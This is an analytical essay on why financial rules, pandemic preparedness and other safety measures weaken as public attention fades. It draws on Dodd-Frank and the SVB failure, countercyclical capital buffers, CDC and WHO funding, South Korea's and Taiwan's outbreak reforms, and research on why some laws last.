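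Climate policy that builds slowly over successive waves of attention can still do much good, because every fraction of a degree of warming avoided reduces the damage. This has more to do with the climate than with attention cycles. If a danger arrives all at once, or becomes irreversible after a certain point, a government might get only one or two waves of attention before it is too late, and the rules made during the first would have to be close to adequate.

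## What happens to financial rules when the crisis fades?

Opponents of climate laws attacked them openly, but financial rules more often weaken with little public fight, because few voters follow them once a crisis is over. A banking crisis is sudden and frightening enough to produce strict laws quickly, but the risks those laws are meant to control build up over years when nothing seems wrong.

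### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that financial rules weaken as a crisis fades, a pattern he calls the "regulatory sine curve". *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), his summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how a reform law passes after a crash, regulators apply it with growing hesitation, enforcement is weak, and legislators eventually cut back the law. He traced the pattern in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, and in the early years of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis.

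This happens because only some people have enough at stake to stay involved. In a hypothetical case, a rule costs eight banks $1 billion each a year and saves the public $16 billion a year by making crises rarer. Each bank has reason to hire lawyers to comment on every draft. The public's gain is about $123 for each of 130 million households, and hardly anyone will read a draft rule for that. A crash changes this for a while because politicians can win votes by taking up the public's cause. Coffee adds that even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the industry, since limits on systemic risk (the danger that one firm's failure brings down others) can reduce lending and employment. He therefore calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan".

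The political scientist Pepper Culpepper came to a similar view by studying the rules on corporate takeovers. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2012) argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence business has over its rules. When an issue gets little public attention, officials depend on the industry's expertise and few reporters question it. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) concludes that lobbying on such issues was still thriving in a decade of louder, more populist politics.

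*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examined ten famous booms and busts since the 18th century and found that governments tended to loosen regulation and supervision during the boom and tighten them after the bust. The pattern extends beyond American politics. The cases run from the English stock market crash of 1720 to the crisis of 2008 and include Japan, South Korea, Ireland, Spain and Sweden, according to The New Republic.

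But a list of famous disasters leaves out booms in which regulators kept the rules strict and no crisis followed, so it cannot show how often loosening leads to a crisis. Rules also weaken at very different speeds. In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance and separated commercial from investment banking. The separation lasted until 1999, while deposit insurance is still in force, probably because depositors across the country value it and it helps banks attract customers.

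### The $50 billion threshold

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. It required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, cash-like assets, stress tests and plans for the bank's own failure. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

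Medium-sized banks wanted the threshold raised above $50 billion. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise it when his bank had about $40 billion in assets. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the law is named after, also thought $50 billion was too low, though by then he sat on the board of a bank approaching that size.

On 24 May 2018, seven years and ten months after Dodd-Frank, President Trump signed a law that raised the threshold for the stricter standards to $250 billion in assets. The Fed could still apply them to banks with more than $100 billion. While the bill was before Congress, Dagher noted in ProMarket that the new administration had promised to roll back Dodd-Frank as the stock market was breaking records. In *The Regulatory Sine Curve*, Coffee (2019) considered the retreat predictable.

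The bill had support from both parties, including 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus. There was a reasonable case for raising the threshold somewhat. But the American economy grew by about 37 percent in cash terms between 2010 and 2018, and a threshold that kept pace with it would have risen to just under $70 billion.

In October 2019 the Fed used its discretion to relax many of the requirements for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. SVB, which served technology start-ups, then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

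On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of these bonds. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, but California's regulator closed it that day. Customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money because 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured.

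### How far was the 2018 law to blame?

Seven weeks later, the Fed published a review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which put the bank's managers first among the causes of SVB's failure (Federal Reserve, 2023). It also found that supervisors had underestimated SVB's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about the ones they identified. According to KQED's summary, the review said that the 2019 changes and less assertive supervision had let the bank's problems fester.

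According to the review, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter rules might not have prevented SVB's failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The best evidence for that concerns liquidity, the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash. The review estimates that SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the earlier liquidity rule's requirement in December 2022, which would have put it in breach three months before the run. Stress tests are weaker evidence. Under the relaxed rules, SVB was not due to take one until 2024, but the Fed's 2022 scenario was a recession with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

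Critics thought the review blamed a law for other people's mistakes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. The law firm Davis Polk noted that a later report by the Fed's inspector general did not blame the loosening for weaker supervision, except for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That exception is important because it covers the years just before the bank's fastest growth, when the old threshold would have forced SVB to strengthen its risk management.

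The strongest challenge came in 2026 from a review that Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, had commissioned from the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports the review's finding that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Bowman said that the 2018 law had not caused the delay. The review's second instalment found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not solved the problem. It attributed the failure to divided authority between the Fed's board and its regional banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

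Both officials had a stake in the answer. Barr had helped design Dodd-Frank and wanted tougher rules, while Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes and wanted to ease rules further. The Fed did not release Starling's full report with the September findings. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes those findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. In a letter to Bowman, senators on the Senate Banking Committee objected that both official inquiries had already faulted the 2019 rule.

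The two reviews also address partly different questions. Starling explains why supervisors were slow to act on what they knew, but a liquidity requirement binds a bank even when its supervisors hesitate. The loosening therefore probably made SVB's failure more likely. Much of the loosening was the Fed's choice, though, since the 2018 law allowed it to keep strict standards for a bank of SVB's size. Bad management, rising interest rates and hesitant supervisors might have brought the bank down even under the old rules.

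### From a planned increase to a planned cut

SVB's failure held attention only briefly. Regulators protected all of its depositors, which left few victims to campaign for reform, and Congress did not restore the old threshold. But Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) explains that Barr's cover letter to the review listed changes the Fed should make. In July 2023, he and other regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks.

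That plan would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for the banks it covered, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). By 2024 Barr had retreated to a 9 percent increase for the very largest banks. Banks had fought the first version with television adverts during football games, which does not fit Culpepper's account that businesses prefer to avoid public attention. But the adverts warned about the cost of loans and probably led few viewers to study capital rules.

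After Barr left the post in early 2025, policy moved the other way. In November 2025 regulators eased the largest banks' leverage ratio, which requires capital against all of a bank's assets, however safe. In March 2026 they replaced the 2023 plan with three new proposals, which R Street Institute welcomes in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These would cut capital requirements by about 5 percent, according to CFi.CN's Chinese news report *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). The Fed has scheduled its final vote for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

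These percentages cover different groups of banks, so they are not strictly comparable. But three years after what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history, the official plan had clearly gone from raising capital requirements to cutting them. Bowman argues that requirements should match risk more closely and that banks need certainty to plan.

Other changes are even easier to miss. Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent, which could weaken enforcement without changing any rules. The Fed also plans to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth, which banks had hoped for, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). This is sensible in itself, because a fixed threshold covers more banks each year without anyone deciding that it should.

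### Stress tests and international standards

Much of the post-crisis system has nevertheless survived, and large banks still hold far more capital than they did in 2007. The Fed still runs annual stress tests, in which it imagines a severe recession and estimates how much capital each large bank would lose. The result sets part of the bank's requirement:

stress buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + planned dividends

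Suppose a bank starts with capital worth 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In the stress test its capital falls to 8.5 percent, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 percent. The fall of 3.5 points plus the dividends gives a buffer of 4 percent, on top of the basic minimum of 4.5 percent. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5 percent, however well the bank does in the test.

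Coffee (2018) thought stress tests might have been the most useful part of Dodd-Frank, and saw their loosening as predictable too. The Fed loosened them further on 30 September 2026, when it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

Averaging annual test results makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a new weakness raises a bank's result from 4 to 6 percent, the bank needs a buffer of only 5 percent at first. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but it may also help banks arrange their assets to suit the test. Even so, an annual test is hard to abandon quietly, because investors expect the results each summer.

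International standards have also lasted, though imperfectly. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed in 2010 to raise the core capital minimum from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, with a further buffer of 2.5 percent. The committee cannot enforce its standards, but a country that falls short has to explain itself to the others. But governments also wait for each other. In January 2025 British regulators postponed the last part of the standards to 2027, partly because they did not know what the United States would do.

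### Raising capital in good times

The Basel agreement also included a tool that works against the cycle Dagher described. The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that regulators require when risks are building up and release when a crisis comes, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting back their lending. The committee's guide starts from the gap between private debt, as a share of the economy, and its long-run trend:

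buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5 percent when it is above 10. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 percent, so a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £2.5 billion of capital.

In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament gave a legal basis in 2013, makes the decision. The Bank had published reports on financial stability before 2008, and had warned about cheap credit and rising debt, but it could not make banks hold more capital. The committee can set the buffer itself, and can make recommendations that regulators must either follow or publicly reject with reasons. It must publish a report twice a year, even when no one is worried.

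| Date of decision | New buffer rate | In force |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 |
| December 2019 | 2% | Cancelled before it took effect |
| March 2020 | 0% | At once |
| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 |

Banks normally get a year to prepare for an increase in the buffer, but a cut takes effect immediately. The committee also relied on its own judgement. British debt was below its long-run trend in 2017, so the guide alone would have given a buffer of zero.

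When COVID-19 arrived, the Bank of England estimated that releasing the countercyclical capital buffer would support up to £190 billion of lending. The release's actual effect on lending is hard to measure because the government was guaranteeing many loans at the same time. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee rebuilt the buffer within about three years and has since left it at 2 percent, as Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports.

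The Fed adopted a framework for the same buffer in 2016 but has never set it above zero. In March 2019, nearly ten years into an economic expansion, its board voted 4–1 to leave it there, so the Fed had no buffer of this kind to release a year later. The defence is that American banks already faced demanding requirements, including the stress tests, and did not need another layer. But regulators can cut the buffer in a downturn only if they have already raised it, and a board under pressure from banks will find it easier to wait.

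### A warning about AI borrowing

The committee's latest report shows a standing body (a permanent institution with a duty to assess a risk) identifying a danger before a crisis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that the financing of AI has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the company's chips. If one firm in such a loop gets into trouble, its investors, suppliers and lenders may all lose money at once.

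The Bank expects AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The report also says that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control, and that more capable models are making cyberattacks and system failures a greater threat to finance. The committee did not need a new law or a public campaign to take up AI financing or the dangers of the technology itself.

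Nobody yet knows whether the warning about borrowing is right, and a body that must report twice a year is bound to name some dangers that never materialise. Acting on a risk is also harder than reporting it. On the day of the warning, the committee kept its benchmark for bank capital at 13 percent, a percentage point lower than until late 2025, and planned to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). That may be reasonable, since much of the AI borrowing comes from bond investors, not British banks. But the decision shows that a permanent committee can keep watching a risk and still ease the protections against it, especially when the government wants faster growth.

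### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks it is often good to loosen laws passed in a crisis. *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* traces the Dodd-Frank Act's costly implementation to its political origins. In her account, legislators have to act before anyone understands a crisis, so they adopt whatever proposals are at hand. Their mistakes are then hard to undo, because a repeal needs the approval of both chambers and the president. She proposes that financial laws passed in a crisis expire after about five years unless Congress, knowing more about their effects by then, renews them.

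Coffee accepts that legislators can overreact, but he thinks expiry would make the sine curve steeper. If serious reform can pass only after a crash, a renewal vote a few years later would come when the public had lost interest and the industry was fully organised. Opponents could then block the renewal, or demand concessions for allowing it, instead of having to build a majority for repeal.

The $50 billion threshold gives both Romano and Coffee some support. As Romano might have expected, Congress took nearly eight years to change it, although even one of the law's main sponsors thought it was too low. But Congress then raised it fivefold, which looks more like Coffee's account. With a five-year sunset clause, all of Dodd-Frank would have come up for renewal in July 2015, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed it, controlled both chambers.

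Romano's proposal also assumes that legislators can learn whether a law works during years without a crisis. Banks will tell them what the law costs, but a crisis it prevented is easy to overlook. A scheduled review that leaves the law in force until Congress votes to change it would meet part of her objection without letting opponents end the law by blocking its renewal.

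## Why does pandemic preparedness decline between outbreaks?

Legislators have to renew most of the money for pandemic preparedness every year, so preparedness can decline without anyone voting to end it. A financial rule, by contrast, stays in force until someone changes it. Health officials call it "panic and neglect" when governments spend heavily during an outbreak, then let staff, laboratories and stockpiles run down until the next one. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* is a 2017 report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness on how governments could pay for preparedness between outbreaks.

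### American funding since 2001

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with large yearly grants to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. HSToday reports that the grants fell from a high of $940 million in fiscal year 2002 to $651 million in 2016. A government fact sheet, *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, gives $584 million for 2013, and Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) gives $735 million each for 2025 and 2026. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but the last column below adjusts them using American consumer prices.

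| Fiscal year | Grants ($ million) | In 2025 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | about 1,680 |
| 2013 | 584 | about 810 |
| 2016 | 651 | about 870 |
| 2025 | 735 | 735 |

After inflation, the main US preparedness grants were worth less than half as much in 2025 as in 2002, and about 16 percent less than in 2016, although in cash terms they fell and then partly recovered. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but it did not raise the grants' real value. A similar programme for hospitals shrank from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016, before adjusting for inflation.

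Some of this decline may be reasonable, since states did not have to buy the same laboratory equipment every year. The grants are also still far larger than anything comparable before 2001, as Downs's account would predict. "Neglect" here means a slow decline to a level still above where funding started, which we would expect if voters only weakly reward preparedness.

Congress also approves emergency money after an outbreak begins, but how quickly it acts varies. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it approved about $5.4 billion. When the Zika virus reached the Americas, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress took until late September to approve $1.1 billion. In the meantime, officials used leftover Ebola money and took about $44 million from state preparedness grants, so the response to one outbreak reduced readiness for others. Congress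 later set up a small reserve that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could use immediately. In January 2020, this reserve provided $105 million for the COVID-19 response before Congress passed any new funding.

The CDC's regular budget for its main programmes stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021 and reached $9.2 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Those amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by about 43 percent between 2011 and 2025, so a budget of $6.5 billion in 2011 would have had to reach $9.3 billion to keep pace. The CDC also received billions in temporary COVID-19 money, including $4.3 billion from a single law in March 2020. A health department can buy masks with a grant that ends in two years, but it will struggle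 to hire and keep an experienced epidemiologist with one. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for higher funding, argues for regular grants for this reason and says many states now face a sudden drop in funding as the temporary money runs out.

A decline also may not show up in budget figures. Congress kept the CDC's funding roughly flat in 2026 and rejected most of the deep cuts the Trump administration had proposed. But between late 2024 and May 2026 the agency lost about 3,600 staff, or 28 percent of its workforce, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). For 2027 the administration has proposed $5.5 billion for the CDC's main programmes, 41 percent less than in 2026. Part of that reduction is money that would move with programmes to other agencies, and the group puts the real cut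 at 31 percent.

### International money before and after 2020

International aid swung much more. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated that donors spent under $400 million on pandemic preparedness in poorer countries in 2019, less than 1 percent of all health aid. In 2020 donors spent about $13.7 billion on the response to COVID-19, more than 30 times as much.

In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare adequately for pandemics. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank that September to supply some of it. By the end of 2024 the fund had awarded $885 million over two rounds of grants, less than a tenth of one year's estimated gap. It asked donors for another $2 billion in 2024, and by the end of October they had pledged about half. The fund says its grants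 attract several times as much money from other sources, but some governments might have spent that money anyway. G20 HLIP's *Closing the Deal* (2025), a report by an expert panel that advises the G20 group of large economies, still called for the fund to have more money and work faster.

The fund is a lasting gain, because nothing like it existed before COVID-19. But it depends on repeated fundraising, and donors lose interest as memories of the pandemic fade.

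### South Korea after MERS

On 4 May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from Bahrain with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of known patients. He visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) reports that the outbreak reached 186 people and that five patients infected 153 of them. Thirty-eight people died. People were afraid to go to hospitals because they did not know which had cases.

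Parliament set up a special committee, which held nine hearings during the outbreak and called in doctors and directors from the affected hospitals. It then asked the national auditor to investigate. The changes that followed dealt with specific failures:

- **Testing:** The disease agency could now ask the drug regulator to let companies sell a new diagnostic test in an emergency, without the usual review.
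- **Tracing:** Officials gained the power to obtain infected people's location data. They also had to publish where patients had been, so that others could tell whether they were at risk.
- **The disease agency:** The government raised its rank and hired more epidemiologists. It also opened an emergency centre that operated day and night.

South Korea had its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later officials met test manufacturers and promised quick approval, and on 4 February the regulator approved the first kit. According to figures a congressional committee chair gave in a hearing, South Korea had tested more than 35,000 people by 25 February, while the United States had tested 425. On those figures, South Korea had tested about 500 times as many people per capita.

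The United States had also had an emergency approval law since 2004, and approved its first COVID-19 test on the same day. Kim attributes the difference to the events that led to each law. Congress wrote the American law after the anthrax letters, when the main worry was how to give drugs to thousands of people who might have been exposed. South Korea wrote its rule after an outbreak that had spread because doctors did not recognise it. The CDC's faulty first test kits are a simpler explanation, but they did so much damage partly because the United States relied on that one test, and until 29 February other laboratories needed approval before they could use their own.

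A reform designed for the last outbreak can leave other gaps. South Korea's rule covered tests but not vaccines, and the country was slower than the United States to authorise COVID-19 vaccines. The tracing law also compromised patients' privacy, because early in 2020 officials published their movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. The government later limited disclosure to essential information and required officials to delete the data afterwards, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*.

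### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan created a modern disease law and a single disease agency in 1999, but they did not prevent a serious outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* gives 668 likely cases and 181 deaths, though WHO later discarded about half of the cases and counted far fewer deaths. After the infection spread through a hospital in Taipei, the government sealed it with about 1,000 people inside.

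Taiwan's main addition after SARS was a permanent command structure. It opened a national health command centre in 2004, and a revised law let the government place ministries, local authorities and hospitals under one epidemic command during an emergency.

Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China reported an unexplained pneumonia there. They activated the epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan's first confirmed case. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* describes how they updated practices from the 2003 SARS outbreak, such as airport temperature checks and border quarantine, and built up supplies of protective equipment. In early April, *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) reported 267 infections, 227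 of them imported, and two deaths in a population of nearly 24 million.

### Why these reforms lasted

Recent harm at home is the most obvious explanation for why some places stayed prepared. South Koreans remembered MERS well in 2020, and *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* suggests that this helped produce an early response and made people more willing to follow health advice. Recency explains Taiwan's preparedness less well, because nearly 17 years had passed since SARS. Inquiries help explain why the reforms suited the problem, and permanent agencies preserved the knowledge of how to use them.

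SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, mostly around Toronto. An official inquiry identified what had gone wrong, and in 2004 the government created a permanent public health agency. By 2019, the agency's system for spotting foreign outbreaks had almost stopped issuing alerts. In 2021, Canada's auditor general found that the agency had not been adequately prepared for the COVID-19 pandemic and had failed to update or test some of its plans.

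Practice may explain the difference between these countries. South Korea first used its emergency approval rule in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests. When another traveller brought MERS into the country in 2018, nobody else caught it. In December 2019 the disease agency ran an exercise about a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. A rule that officials use every year or two is less likely to decay than one that goes unused until the next catastrophe, and officials can find its faults while they are still easy to fix.

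South Korea and Taiwan show that an outbreak can leave capacity that lasts for years. The evidence for cause and effect is fairly strong, because a specific failure in 2015 led to a specific power that officials used in 2020. But both countries had nearly all of the ingredients, so comparing them can't establish which ingredient mattered most. People also study these two countries because they did well, so their records can't show how often outbreaks lead to useful reform. And both could control their borders more easily than most countries, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed.

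### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Within months, both had some of the highest reported COVID-19 death rates in the world.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two sets of preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people in early 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, not fewer, though the correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.37).

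Part of this was an illusion. Better-prepared countries count deaths more completely, and rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. For 183 countries they calculated

mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at US death rates for each age group

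Excess deaths are deaths above the normal number, so estimates of them depend less on how many people a country tested. If a young country would have had 10,000 excess deaths at American rates for each age group but had 18,000, its ratio is 1.8. With this measure, the correlation between preparedness scores and deaths turned negative (−0.39). After adjustment for national income, countries that scored five points higher had ratios 0.21 lower on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.35). The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

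That result is less secure than it looks, because it disappeared when the team used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, and because several of the researchers had helped produce the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same institute as Ledesma's main analysis, but looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died. Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with either, but infections were lower where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted each other.

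The most convincing explanation is that the scores partly measure how rich and well governed a country is. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, among 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging ones. Ledesma and colleagues' own figures also support this explanation. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, compared with only −0.23 for having a national emergency plan. The correlation for exercising the plan was −0.12, too small to distinguish from chance.

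This last figure is a weak reason to doubt that practice matters, because the index relied on public evidence that an exercise had taken place. It could not measure whether anyone learned from the exercise, or whether political leaders would listen to the officials who had taken part. A ranking of countries by their plans for an AI emergency would have the same weakness.

### A treaty without its working parts

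WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their first deadline in May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, two years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over.

Negotiators left the most disputed part of the Agreement to an annex on sharing pathogens. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Countries that supply them want a guaranteed share of the resulting products. In 2007, Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it expected that it could not afford the vaccines. The Agreement promises both rapid sharing and fair access, but countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on the annex.

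WHO member states were supposed to finish negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026, but that month they extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two proposals. African governments want the countries that supply samples and data to keep control of them, and want companies to accept binding obligations before they get access. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible terms. Richer countries argue that strict contracts for every user would slow research and drive companies to get their data elsewhere. Supporters of binding obligations reply that voluntary promises would leave poor countries dependent on charity.

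More public attention would not remove this conflict of interest, but it could make leaving it unresolved more politically damaging. In September 2026 one of the Agreement's architects warned about the effects of delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That month's talks ended without consensus, and a few delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November WHO's director-general told negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). That round produced no annex either, though governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

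Governments made faster progress where they could amend existing rules. In June 2024 they revised the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The changes took effect in September 2025 and created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the changes and left WHO in January 2026. By then WHO had already cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

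An incomplete treaty can still become useful, as the Vienna Convention on ozone did once the Montreal Protocol added controls. Another outbreak could push negotiators to strengthen the Pandemic Agreement in the same way, but that would be too late to help countries prepare for that outbreak. Even if governments adopt the annex in May 2027, the Agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, more than seven years after WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic.

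## Which institutional designs outlast public attention?

South Korea's emergency testing rule still worked five years after the outbreak that led to it, while the public health agency that Canada created after SARS let some of its plans go out of date. Political scientists who track laws after they pass have found similar differences in fields from taxation to air travel. Their research suggests why some measures last, although most of it concerns benefits and markets rather than safety rules.

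### Why some laws last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six American reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised interests. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, one of those that unravelled, abolished many tax breaks and used the money to cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 percent. Within about a decade, Congress had raised rates again and restored many of the breaks. The groups that wanted the breaks were still active, and the same committees could still grant them.

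In 1978 Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes, a reform that lasted. At the end of 1984 it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had run the old system. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, writes that the airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, while new ones appeared and companies invested in route networks that suited an open market. Restoring the old rules would have required rebuilding the agency and finding airlines willing to support it. Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they break up the alliance of officials and interest groups behind the old policy.

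Airline deregulation is an awkward model for a safety rule, because it lasted by removing a regulator and a safety rule needs one. Much of the research on policy feedback also concerns programmes that pay people, such as Medicare, which Patashnik and Zelizer describe as a tremendous political success. But regulated companies, like the banks in Coffee's account, keep fighting the rules. For example, the European Union's carbon dioxide limits for new cars carry heavy fines, but in 2025 the EU gave manufacturers three years instead of one to meet that year's target.

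Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked every domestic programme that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik summarises their results in Grossmann's interview *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?* In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of major change or termination, including about a 1 percent chance of termination. At 4.5 percent a year, 37 percent of programmes would undergo major change or end within a decade. The risk then falls, partly because the weakest programmes have already ended and perhaps also because programmes gain supporters with age.

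Programmes were in more danger when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since their creation. Patashnik also cites Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone than a law that passed with the same number of votes drawn from both parties. That fits the comparison between Britain's climate law and the Inflation Reduction Act.

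A law's sponsors often cannot both win a majority for it and make it hard to undo. Scheffler (2024) examined the parts of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, that Congress or the courts later removed, some before they took effect. He attributes their removal partly to trade-offs between passing the law and entrenching it. Patashnik points to timing, since people saw some of the law's costs at once but had to wait three or four years for many of its benefits.

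Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, suggest designing policies to become harder to reverse with time. They ask three questions of any proposal:

1. What would make it difficult to reverse immediately?
2. What would increase support among the people it already covers?
3. What would extend it to more people?

They consider an answer to the first question useful but answers to the other two essential. They also warn against "big bang" policies that require everyone to change at once, because these usually fail to pass or provoke a reaction that derails them. They prefer measures like a minor provision of the American health reform that let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26, which gained supporters almost immediately.

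This framework for choosing policies rests on past cases that nobody designed with it in mind. Another difficulty, which Levin and colleagues acknowledge, is that small steps have to add up before time runs out. A safety measure that needs ten years to gather supporters could survive every vote and still be too late.

### A duty to reply

Some laws require governments to respond publicly to advice from independent experts. British ministers, for example, must respond to the Climate Change Committee even when they reject its advice.

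The US Office of Technology Assessment had no such power over anyone. It opened in 1974 to advise Congress on subjects ranging from acid rain to lie detector accuracy. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and the next year they cut off the office's budget of about $22 million. They never repealed the law that created the office, so it still legally exists.

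Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames the loss of the office on conservative hostility to independent advice and wants Congress to rebuild it. Its opponents had argued that legislators could get the same analysis elsewhere. The office often took more than a year to finish a report, which made that argument easier to make, and no committee or minister had to respond to its reports.

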